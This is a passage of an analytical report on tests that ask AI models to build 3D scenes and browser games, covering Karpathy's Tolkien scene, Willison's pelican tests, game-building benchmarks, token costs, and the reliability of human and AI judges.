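As a remedy, commenters suggested using a different text, such as an obscure story, a book with no film or illustrations, a book published after the model's training, or an extract from an unpublished novel set in an invented world. One of them gave Opus 5 the first page and a half of *Neuromancer*, William Gibson's 1984 science fiction novel, and asked for the same kind of scene. Opus declined to use the text verbatim on copyright grounds but still made a scene, which the commenter found interesting and shared.

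Several people thought it was ironic for an AI model to be worried about copyright. This also makes it harder to test models on books they haven't seen, since most of those are recent and under copyright. If one model narrates the passage and another paraphrases it, viewers may prefer the first scene for reasons unrelated to 3D graphics. *The Lord of the Rings* is under copyright too, but the reports of Karpathy's run mention no such refusal, so the behaviour may depend on the prompt or the harness. A tester who writes a new passage avoids the copyright problem and also knows that no model has read it.

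An unfamiliar passage needs more description than Tolkien's first sentence. If it were equally sparse, a model could hardly get anything wrong, because nobody would know what the place was supposed to look like. The opening of *Neuromancer* is better because a viewer can check for a sky the colour of a dead television channel and a barman with a prosthetic arm.

Another commenter proposed the opposite, asking models to draw a MacBook. Everybody knows what one looks like, so any mistake is obvious, whereas a pelican on a bicycle or a fantasy world can look like almost anything. The two proposals conflict because mistakes are easier to see in a familiar subject than in an unfamiliar one, but a familiar subject is also easier for models to draw from memory.

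Changing a few details of a familiar text might achieve some of both. A test that asked a model to list the spells in the Harry Potter books had the same problem, since the model might remember them from training. One proposed solution was to add invented spells and see whether the model found them. A tester could do the same to Tolkien by giving Bag End a square blue door and a chimney shaped like a teapot. If the model's scene had a round green door, the model would have relied on memory instead of the text. Wu and colleagues had done something similar when they asked GPT-4 for an upside-down unicorn.

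It would be even simpler to run the task without the passage, as the critic suggested, and compare the results. If people couldn't tell which scenes came from models given the text, the passage would be adding nothing to the test.

### One roll of the dice

Commenters who wanted to try the test on other models couldn't, because Karpathy hadn't published the prompt, whereas anyone can copy Willison's in full. One commenter pointed out that another user had taken Karpathy's idea and made something similar or better, so the exact wording probably didn't matter much. That is some evidence that Karpathy's result wasn't a fluke, but if two people use different wording and get different scenes, they can't tell whether the model or the wording caused the difference.

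A related complaint applies to any test run only once. Models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good scene on one try and a bad one on the next. One commenter compared judging models on a single run to calling one die better than another because it rolled a six first.

Some made-up numbers show how bad the problem is. Suppose two models are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of making a scene that viewers like. With one run each, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them succeeds and a tester declares it the winner. A more careful tester could run each model three times and declare a winner only if one succeeds every time and the other never does. For two equal models, this would happen about 3% of the time:

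```
2 × (0.5)³ × (0.5)³ = 0.031
```

But the careful tester would also miss most real differences. If one model succeeds 80% of the time and the other 40%, the better model wins all three while the other loses all three only 11% of the time:

```
(0.8)³ × (0.6)³ = 0.512 × 0.216 = 0.111
```

Pelicans have the same problem, but they are cheap enough that a person can draw 30 of them and stop worrying about it.

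Several commenters also liked being able to take in a whole pelican at a glance. One commenter imagined a Willison talk with videos of Middle-earth from 2026 to 2029 in place of the pelicans, and predicted that the speaker would end up showing screenshots. Another suspected that the popularity of such tests had more to do with how well videos and 3D animations do on social media.

Willison found a partial solution in November. He had two OpenAI models make the same three.js animation, then had one of them produce a 20-second square video that played both animations at once, one above the other. This works if the same things happen at about the same time in both. Two versions of Bilbo's party might have different shots in a different order, so a tester would have to fix the length and order of the shots. The model would then have fewer decisions to make, and those decisions are much of what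 the test is supposed to reveal.

Viewers disagreed about what counts as a mistake even within a single scene. One could forgive the floating windows but was disappointed that Opus had made Bilbo vanish by magic. Another thought that taking a dry, humorous passage literally was a perfectly good joke, and that it looked wrong only to people who knew the rest of the story. The first viewer's side had a good reply, which is that the ring shows Opus was drawing on the rest of the story too. Anyone designing a rating scale would have to decide in advance whether a joke like this gains or loses points.

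### Credit for three.js or for the harness

Some commenters thought the scene mainly showed that Anthropic had trained its models to write three.js. They noted that nearly all the demonstrations on the day Claude Fable came out used three.js, and assumed that people with early access had made them, perhaps at Anthropic's request. People may also have chosen three.js because it is popular and well documented. Its scenes run in any browser, so they are the easiest kind of 3D work to share.

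If Opus knew only three.js, it should do much worse with other tools. Commenters described good results from Claude models with Blender, a professional 3D program, and with Python code that built shapes from their corner points. One had used Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 to move a browser game from three.js to a smaller library, which cut the page from about 600 kilobytes to 50. Willison (2026) later reported a similar conversion in *47 posts tagged “hacker-news”*. He had made a Fabergé egg with a sea slug theme in three.js, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote it in JavaScript without a library. The two eggs weren't identical, and he didn't fully understand why. Both conversions started from a finished program that already contained the shapes and their positions, so they are better evidence that a model can write code without three.js than that it can design without it.

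Older evidence suggests that the choice of tool matters. In November 2025, *Pelican on a Bike* (Willison 2025) described how the user beetle_b asked several models for a pelican on a bicycle in POV-Ray, a program that renders 3D scenes from its own description language. Most models wrote files that POV-Ray couldn't read, and beetle_b had to paste the error messages back to them. Claude Opus 4 put a roughly square bicycle frame in the wrong place and stood the pelican on top. Willison presumed that POV-Ray was harder than SVG because the models had seen fewer examples of it. Those models were much weaker than Opus 5. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could make Willison a handsome pelican in Blender, with its wings on the handlebars and its feet on the pedals, although he had to ask twice for improvements.

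One commenter proposed Blender as the standard tool for Karpathy's test. They thought three.js was an awkward way to animate a story, so it was hard to tell how much of a clumsy result was due to the model. They argued that people already know what is possible in Blender because human artists have made superb films with it. Another commenter thought it was too early to use Blender, because characters need a rig, a kind of skeleton that lets an animator move them, and models couldn't yet do the smaller steps well.

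Switching every test to Blender would replace one kind of tool knowledge with another. Using both tools would be more informative, because it would show whether the models rank in the same order. The robotics tests suggest they might not. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as the best Claude models when writing Python programs to control the four-legged robot, but fell far behind when controlling the motors directly. Berman and colleagues concluded that a model's score depends as much on the robot and the control method as on the model.

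The harness can also affect the result, since it can expand a vague request and steer the model towards correcting itself. One commenter had built a benchmark of Pokémon drawings in SVG to measure models without that influence. But most people who use a coding model use it in a harness, so a test of the two together may be more useful to them. Such a test is misleading only if a tester gives one model a better harness than another and attributes the difference in results to the model.

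A harness that takes screenshots also doesn't guarantee that the model will detect visual errors in them. In August, Willison had GPT-5.6 Sol build a game about raccoon thieves in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to *30 posts tagged “game-design”* (Willison, 2026), each raccoon had one eyeball so large that it hung over the animal's head as a giant black sphere. The model had reviewed screenshots during the work but left the eyeballs as they were. Willison asked about the spheres and told the model to fix them, and it did.

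A commenter who was making a browser game had noticed something similar in Opus. It could take screenshots and recognise problems in them, but it tended to look for one bug, fix it and stop. The commenter thought this discipline was admirable for business software but terrible for a game, where the look depends on many small things at once. If that is right, Karpathy's test partly measures whether a model keeps looking for mistakes after finding the first. A better harness could encourage this but not replace it.

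### A strange job interview

Some commenters dismissed the test as a benchmark because nobody's job consists of turning one sentence of Tolkien into JavaScript. One advised companies to rerun tasks from their own work on each new model and compare quality, cost and speed. Another said the test reminded them of when Microsoft asked applicants for programming jobs how they would move Mount Fuji.

Defenders usually argue that a test can be useful without resembling the job, as long as it predicts performance on the job. The pelican test did so for about a year. Karpathy's test might predict something too, but in August there was no evidence either way.

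Karpathy also thinks people will want to walk around in stories that a model builds on request, and for that use the scene is a sample of the product. Commenters who knew the games industry were the harshest critics of this idea. A former game developer thought it misunderstood what players want, and proposed judging AI games by how many people play one for more than 15 minutes. They didn't know of any that had kept even one player that long. That claim was sweeping, but the proposed measure is a proper one and doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

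Willison quotes two comments that predate Karpathy's post. In April 2025 John Carmack, the programmer known for *Doom*, predicted that people would one day get a whole game from a prompt, but that dedicated teams would still make far better ones. In November 2025 Felix Nolan complained about a game whose planets kept repeating the same laboratory and the same robot factory. In his view, a big world is worth exploring because somebody put each thing there for a reason. A model asked to build Bag End may well be able to fill it, but it is less clear what the model would put over the next hill, and the Middle-earth scene doesn't extend that far.

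### Karpathy's employer

Commenters also pointed out that Karpathy works for the company whose model he was praising. One thought readers should put "Anthropic spokesman" in front of his name. Another said he had been a reasonable voice until recently, when he still thought reliable agents were a decade away, but had since changed his story to suit his employer.

The dates don't support the second accusation. Willison (2026), in *43 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”*, quotes Karpathy's remarks in order. Karpathy's October 2025 estimate of about a decade was for an agent that could stand in for an employee or an intern. He complained that the models of the time weren't intelligent enough, couldn't learn on the job and weren't "multimodal enough". In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He joined Anthropic in May, three months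 after announcing that he had changed his mind. In his August post he was still complaining about multimodality.

His job may still have influenced what he chose to post. If Opus 5 had spent two hours on a scene that didn't run, an Anthropic employee would have had less reason than an outsider to post about it. The published code shows that the scene and its faults are real, but a comparison with rival models would be more convincing from people who don't work for Anthropic.

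## Other tests that ask models to build 3D scenes and games, July to December 2026

Nobody seems to have run Karpathy's task systematically on other models. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and Gemini 4, Fable 5.2 and several strong open-weight models had followed by the end of November, but no published comparison shows what each would build from Tolkien's opening with a million tokens. The Decoder reported that Karpathy posted the scene's source code, but a tester would also need his prompt and harness to repeat the test.

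The closest test to a rerun of Karpathy's came in November, when Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.2 for a three.js animation in which Yonkers, a city just north of New York, stands up as a giant robot and stomps around Manhattan, Queens and Brooklyn. The next day he gave the same prompt to Gemini 4 Carbon in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, and needed a second request to get the result into a single file. Like Karpathy's scene, this is an elaborate joke that few people would spend weeks making by hand. But Willison published his whole prompt, and it requires real map data from OpenStreetMap, so a viewer can check whether Brooklyn is in the right place.

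Few people adopted Karpathy's task, but many were asking models to build 3D worlds at the same time, and some compared models more carefully than he had.

### Shumer's shooter and its imitators

Karpathy's scene came late in a craze for games made with Opus 5. 新智元 traces the craze to AI investor Matt Shumer's video of a browser-based shooting game in the style of *Call of Duty*. Shumer used no ready-made art, so even the textures came from code Opus wrote. He put his prompt on GitHub as Claude-of-Duty, and others adapted it. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) reports that by 10 August players were posting shooters with titles like "Modern Claudefare", many of them made with Opus 5 or DeepSeek.

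The prompt is only three paragraphs long and contains no plan for the code. It first sets the standard, a shooter that matches big-budget commercial games in everything from textures to physics. It then instructs the main agent to split the work among sub-agents, copies of a model with one job each, and to keep them working in a loop. Another sub-agent, the critic, compares the work with a real game, names the biggest gap, and sends the work back until it is good enough.

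A critic whose only job is to find the next fault could fix a problem that a commenter had noticed in Opus, which tended to find one bug, fix it and stop. The critic gives the builder a reason to continue. It also needs something definite to compare the work with, because an instruction like "make it look good" would let the builder stop too early. That is why 新智元's account of the method stresses a real and demanding example.

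But the critic is also a model, and if it can't detect that a character's feet slide over the ground, the builder will never get that feedback, however many rounds they run. The loop also has no fixed cost. Karpathy set a limit before he started, while Shumer's prompt tells the agents to continue until the critic approves the result, which could take an hour or a week.

*Minecraft*, the game in which players dig and build in a world of cubes, became the most popular thing to copy. The Decoder called it the community's informal test. Pankaj Kumar used Opus 5 and 25 million tokens to make a version with an endless landscape, 15 kinds of terrain, and survival and free-building modes. A *Minecraft* clone is in some ways a better test than a hobbit hole, because millions of people know how the game should behave and anyone can try to break a block and see what happens. Cubes are also easy shapes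 to make, so more of the difficulty lies in the game's rules. But people wrote their own prompts, which may explain some of the differences between clones.

Other users gave several models the same prompt. Chetaslua asked for a Roman ballista in front of a castle, and Opus 5's ballista had more working parts than GPT-5.6 Sol's or Kimi K3's. Harshith compared several models' versions of an Airbus helicopter. The account atomic.chat had four models build three scenes with moving parts, including a tornado crossing a field and a wrecking ball hitting a block of flats, and judged that only Opus 5 built all three convincingly.

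In the ballista and tornado comparisons, the person who posted the results also judged them. Both comparisons appeared within days of Opus 5's release, when a clip of the new model winning was likely to attract more attention than one of it losing. They are decent evidence that Opus 5 was good at this kind of work, but they don't show how often it would beat its rivals.

### What $423 bought

新智元 reports that one 3D game used 690 million tokens and cost $423, or about 61 cents per million tokens. This may well have been Shumer's shooter, but 新智元 doesn't identify the game and The Decoder's description of the shooter gives no price, so neither report establishes that his game cost $423. 新智元 also reports a cycling game that used 1.2 billion tokens and cost $863, a similar rate of about 72 cents per million.

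Both prices are far below Karpathy's $10 per million, probably because most of the tokens were reread text, which is billed at a discount. A count from another project supports this. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, had an earlier model, Opus 4.6, write a card game. The run used 26.0 million tokens and cost about $20, and 25.4 million of those tokens (97.5%) were reread text (METR, 2026).

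A similar mix would explain the $423. Suppose rereading cost a tenth of Opus 5's normal input price, or 50 cents per million, which is the discount that Willison lists for two small models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 5.5. Suppose also that new tokens cost $10 per million on average, as in Karpathy's estimate. Then the bill works out like this:

```
681.8 million tokens reread × $0.50 per million = $341
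  8.2 million new tokens    × $10 per million   = $82

total = $423
```

By this estimate, the game used 690 times as many tokens as Karpathy's budget allowed, but only about eight times as many new ones. It cost 42 times as much. Cost is the safest comparison because it doesn't depend on which tokens are counted. It also shows that Karpathy's run was small by the standards of that week. His scene had to show a hobbit's garden briefly, while the games had to keep working wherever the player went.

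### The same games for every model

Senko Rašić, a programmer, runs a test similar to Willison's pelican test, but with games. *Vibecode Benchmarks* (Rašić, 2026) collects models' attempts at the same four games: a small real-time strategy game, *Minesweeper*, a *Minecraft*-like world and a flying simulator. More than 20 models made the strategy game between February and September 2026. Visitors can play every version in the browser and read its code.

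Some entries include the cost and time, so readers can compare two Claude models released two months apart. Both ran in Claude Code at extra high effort, and neither made *Minesweeper*.

| Game | Opus 5, July | Opus 5.5, September |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | $21, 40 minutes | $14, 47 minutes |
| *Minecraft*-like world | $19, 50 minutes | $14, 48 minutes |
| Flying simulator | $24, 90 minutes | $11, 46 minutes |
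| Total | $64, 180 minutes | $39, 141 minutes |

Opus 5.5 made the three games for 39% less than Opus 5. Part of the saving came from its price per token, which was 20% lower. If the mix of tokens stayed the same, it must also have used about 24% fewer tokens. Most of the time saved was on the flying simulator, and the strategy game took slightly longer. Each game was attempted only once, so that could easily be luck.

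Rašić keeps the games the same across models and aims for a single attempt with no help, but the conditions still vary. Claude models mostly run in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, so a difference between them may come from the harness. Rašić also told Claude Sonnet 5 about one bug and let the model fix it, and repaired a few syntax errors by hand for Gemma 4, a small model from Google. Rašić notes both in the list, which is more than most people who post demos do. The list has no scores, so players have to judge whether Opus 5.5's cheaper games are as good.

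In July somebody posted a larger comparison on Hacker News of nine models, each of which built three worlds in three.js. The models included Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, along with some cheap ones that the creator added to show how much the quality varied. *AI World Bakeoff*, a short summary on the AI news site AInauten, gives no scores and doesn't mention whether the models had the same effort setting or harness. It warns that a polished demo from one creator is weak evidence without some sign that the results would hold for other prompts. Three worlds are better evidence than one, since a model that is good at forests may be bad at cities.

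In the autumn, a programmer compared harnesses as well as models. He or she had GPT-6 Astra, GLM, Qwen and other models build the same hangar in three.js, and ran some of them in several harnesses. One viewer thought GLM's hangars looked much better when it worked outside Codex. Astra's had the most detail but took about five times as long. Another viewer noticed that Astra hadn't opened the browser to look at its work, so not every model goes through Karpathy's cycle of screenshots and corrections unprompted.

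As with Karpathy's scene, viewers asked how much the hangars would change on a second try. The programmer had repeated only the smallest Qwen model and found its results close enough. Some people thought Astra was far ahead, while others could hardly tell the hangars apart. One viewer who had used three.js pointed out that Astra had written its code for an October 2024 version of the library and had skipped some standard ways to improve the lighting. Viewers who didn't know the library couldn't tell from an attractive hangar that its code was two years behind.

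A test that gives two models the same prompt can still end up comparing different tools. In August Willison gave Fable 5 some concept pictures he had made with AI four years earlier for a game about raccoon thieves, and asked it to write the game. Two days later he gave the same prompt to GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that makes heavy use of sub-agents. In *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)*, Willison (2026) thought Sol's was "a much better game", despite the raccoons' giant eyeballs. But Sol had used an image generator to make its textures, so part of the credit belongs to another model.

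### The pelican in three dimensions

On 28 September, Willison tried a 3D version of the pelican test. He asked the free version of Claude, which ran on the new Claude Sonnet 5.5, for a web page showing a pelican on a bicycle, using WebGL, the browser interface through which three.js draws. He called the result "a solid effort". The prompt keeps most of the original test's advantages, since it fits on one line, is free to try and has an obvious subject. It also adds some of the difficulty of Karpathy's scene, because the model has to position both of the pelican's legs and build the far side of the bicycle. A viewer who can rotate the scene would notice a leg that only seemed to reach its pedal from the front.

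One user's first test of GPT-6 Astra was a simple 3D pelican on a bicycle in Blender, shared in *Astra in Action*, an OpenAI forum thread where users post what they have made with the model. OpenAI had also included one in its video for developers. Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT-6 Astra for developers*, spotted it just before the two-minute mark and remarked that Astra "really does believe in" giving the bird a red neckerchief.

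Google made the most elaborate of these tests in November. To advertise Gemini 4 Carbon, it released a game in which the player explores the company's campus in Mountain View, California, as a pelican riding a GBike, one of the bicycles Google provides there. Carbon directed sub-agents that built the objects in Blender from reference pictures made by Google's image models, wrote the game in three.js, and added music from Lyria, Google's music generator.

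Google's game is an advertisement and doesn't work as a test. The description that Willison quoted gives no cost or number of attempts. The game also needed several other AI models besides Carbon, so it compares poorly with Opus 5's shooters, which were made entirely of code. It also shows that moving the pelican test to 3D won't protect it from companies that want to do well on it. By November, both OpenAI and Google had used a 3D pelican to sell a model.

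### Games that get worse on inspection

People usually judged these games from a short video or a few minutes of play, but a longer look can reveal more, as METR's experiment with two card games shows. In March 2026, a METR researcher asked Opus 4.6 to recreate *Slay the Spire*, in which players fight monsters with a deck of cards, and *Balatro*, which is based on poker. The researcher wanted a task that would be too hard for the model and guessed that each game would take an experienced engineer a few months.

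The versions METR asked for were much simpler than the originals. They ran in a text window without graphics, and each had only one starting character or deck. Opus could use up to 60 million tokens on each game. *Slay the Spire* cost about $20 and *Balatro* about $6. The $6 covers only the second attempt at *Balatro*, made after the researcher found the first version's menus too awkward to bother with.

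The researcher played each game for about two hours and found them mostly playable. The fights in *Slay the Spire* felt right, and the researcher could beat the final boss, with some cheating to get there sooner. But the map was very hard to use, some potions and many events were missing, and the shop let players remove a card twice, while the real one allows it only once. The researcher now thought that doing the same work themselves would have taken two to eight weeks. Opus then tried to build the complete games and did badly, leaving obvious faults in one and an unusable interface in the other.

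On 27 July, three days after Opus 5 came out, the researcher added that a closer look at *Slay the Spire* had revealed more problems, moderate ones that might take a while to surface or that only an experienced player would notice. The researcher's general impression was that models' work tends to look good at first but "worse and worse upon deeper examination", whereas first impressions of a person's work are usually more reliable.

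This is one person's view of one game, made by a model that was already two generations old in July. But the games suited a model unusually well, because they involve no movement or quick reactions and websites describe their rules card by card. The mistakes were also easy to prove, because those descriptions and the real game show how each card should work. An original shooter has no such reference, so if a gun in Opus's game does too much damage, a player can't tell whether that is an error or part of the design.

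Commenters on Karpathy's post had noticed much the same thing in the Opus 5 games. One wrote that such games look great in clips but are really bad to play. This commenter had spent several weeks trying to improve a simple game of their own and found that, after a fast start, each change broke something else. Another complained that none of the games had any interesting ideas and that they all shared the same cartoonish shading. If so, the games partly repeat one another, and a tenth example adds little evidence of what the model can do.

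### Letting players vote

By November, researchers had begun to test systematically how well AI agents build 3D games. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses written descriptions of 108 games in 14 genres, each based on part of a popular commercial title. Each description is 2,500 to 5,100 words long and comes with reference pictures. The agent starts with an empty folder and must find 3D models online or generate them. Typical builds took 2.6 to 7.9 hours, depending on the AI model, so most were longer than Karpathy's run. The longest build used 2.13 billion tokens, three times as many as the $423 game.

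They tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's harness and Kimi K3 in Moonshot's. They tested no Claude models, so the results can't show how good the Opus 5 games were.

The first score measures whether the code follows the description. Before seeing any of the games, the evaluators split each requirement into smaller checks. They then write tests to suit each game's code, because no two agents organise a game in the same way. If an attack is supposed to have a short wind-up, one game may store its length as a number, while in another the test has to time the attack. A game's score is the average share of checks passed per requirement. With invented numbers, a game that passes all four checks for one requirement, one of two for the next and none of three for the last would score 50:

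```
(4/4 + 1/2 + 0/3) / 3 = 0.5
```

The best model averaged 64.7 out of 100. Other AI models also played the games and rated how they looked and how well they responded. No model's games reached 70 on either rating.

Finally, people played two games made from the same description, without knowing which models had made them, and voted for the better one. The researchers turned the votes into a strength for each model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which works much like the Elo ratings that Willison used for his pelicans. If two models have strengths a and b, then

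```
chance that the first one wins = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))
```

A model whose strength is 1.1 higher than its rival's should win about 75% of the time. A model's final score is its average chance of winning against the other three.

Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra tied on the tests of their code, but players scored Astra more than twice as high. The gap between the best and worst models was under 15 points for code, 35 for appearance and over 40 for players' votes, so a test that only checks the rules would miss most of what people care about. AI judges came closer to the players' votes, but they rated Kimi K3 well above GLM-5.3, and players did not. Shumer's critic has the same weakness, since players may dislike work that another model rates highly.

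In the logs, the two models that players liked best wrote the least code, typically under 3,000 lines per game, compared with 5,500 for Karpathy's short scene. Bai and colleagues also found that the preferred models tested the running game, not just its code. With only four models, neither pattern proves much about what causes a good game, but the number of lines is clearly a poor measure of quality.

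An earlier benchmark, *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), tested agents on building 140 games in a real game engine. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 55% on the core mechanics, with GPT-5.5 a point behind, and the models did worse on content and presentation. This seems to contradict the complaint that AI games look good but play badly. One likely reason is that people post the games that look best, while a benchmark counts every game.

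### Judging a world without people

Votes are slow to collect, and a faster test would need a program that can judge a 3D world. *WorldBench* (Bakshi, 2026) describes such a program for a task fairly close to Karpathy's. The task has a single prompt of about 2,000 words, which describes a floating island made of cubes, with ten regions, running water, weather, day and night, and four seasons. The prompt specifies where the regions are relative to each other but gives no coordinates, so a model has to work out where to place them so that, for example, the forest is in front of the mountains and the volcano is away from the desert.

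Each of five models wrote one world in three.js. They had up to five rounds to fix errors that stopped the program from running, but they never saw a picture of the island. In that respect WorldBench is closer to the pelican test than to Karpathy's. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3, Grok 4.7 and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The judge uses both the code and the running world, because either can mislead. An early version that looked for keywords gave top marks to a one-line file containing words like "pine" and "lava". From pictures, a visual model reported falling rain in both Fable's jungle and Astra's, so the program took a series of pictures from a fixed camera and counted the pixels that changed. It found that 38.4% changed in Fable's jungle and none changed in Astra's, so Astra lost that part of the credit.

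The code and the pictures did not match for 115 of 365 required items, or 32%. In 105 of those cases, the code included the feature but it did not appear in any picture. For example, Fable's world had code for mist over the highlands that no picture showed, and it got half the points for that item.

To test the judge against known answers, Bakshi disabled five features but left their code in the file. A judge that only read the code gave full credit for four of them. The combined judge reduced the points wrongly awarded from 5.44 to 3.55 out of a possible 7.11, which is still about half. Bakshi didn't compare the scores with people's opinions, and each model made only one world, so the ranking is no more reliable than one based on a single pelican drawing from each model.

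*Code4Scene* (2026), which tests agents on building and editing 3D scenes, compared its AI judge with people. The judge agreed with people's combined ranking on 86.9% of pairs of scenes. The reported rank correlation of 0.738 is the same result in another form, since it is the 86.9% agreement minus the 13.1% disagreement. The judge agreed with individual people 79.4% of the time, almost as often as two people agreed with each other (81.0%).

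These figures may be somewhat flattering because the developers used all the human judgements while designing the judge. They describe the result as an internal check, not a test on new prompts. The check also covers only which scene people prefer, not whether the program behind it works. Bakshi cites WorldCoder-Bench, another benchmark of three.js programs, in which an AI judge's verdicts on screenshots had essentially no correlation with whether the programs did what they should.

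Two other benchmarks address problems that Karpathy's run exposed. In *GameRecreationBench* (2026), an agent plays an existing game and rebuilds it in Godot, a free game engine. The evaluators then replay recorded inputs in the copy, and a judge that can watch video compares it with the original. The judge can therefore check motion against a reference, which a new scene from Tolkien lacks. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026) has 97 tasks, 44 of them 3D games. It includes repairs in which the agent has to find some of the faults itself, as Opus 5 needed to do with the floating windows.
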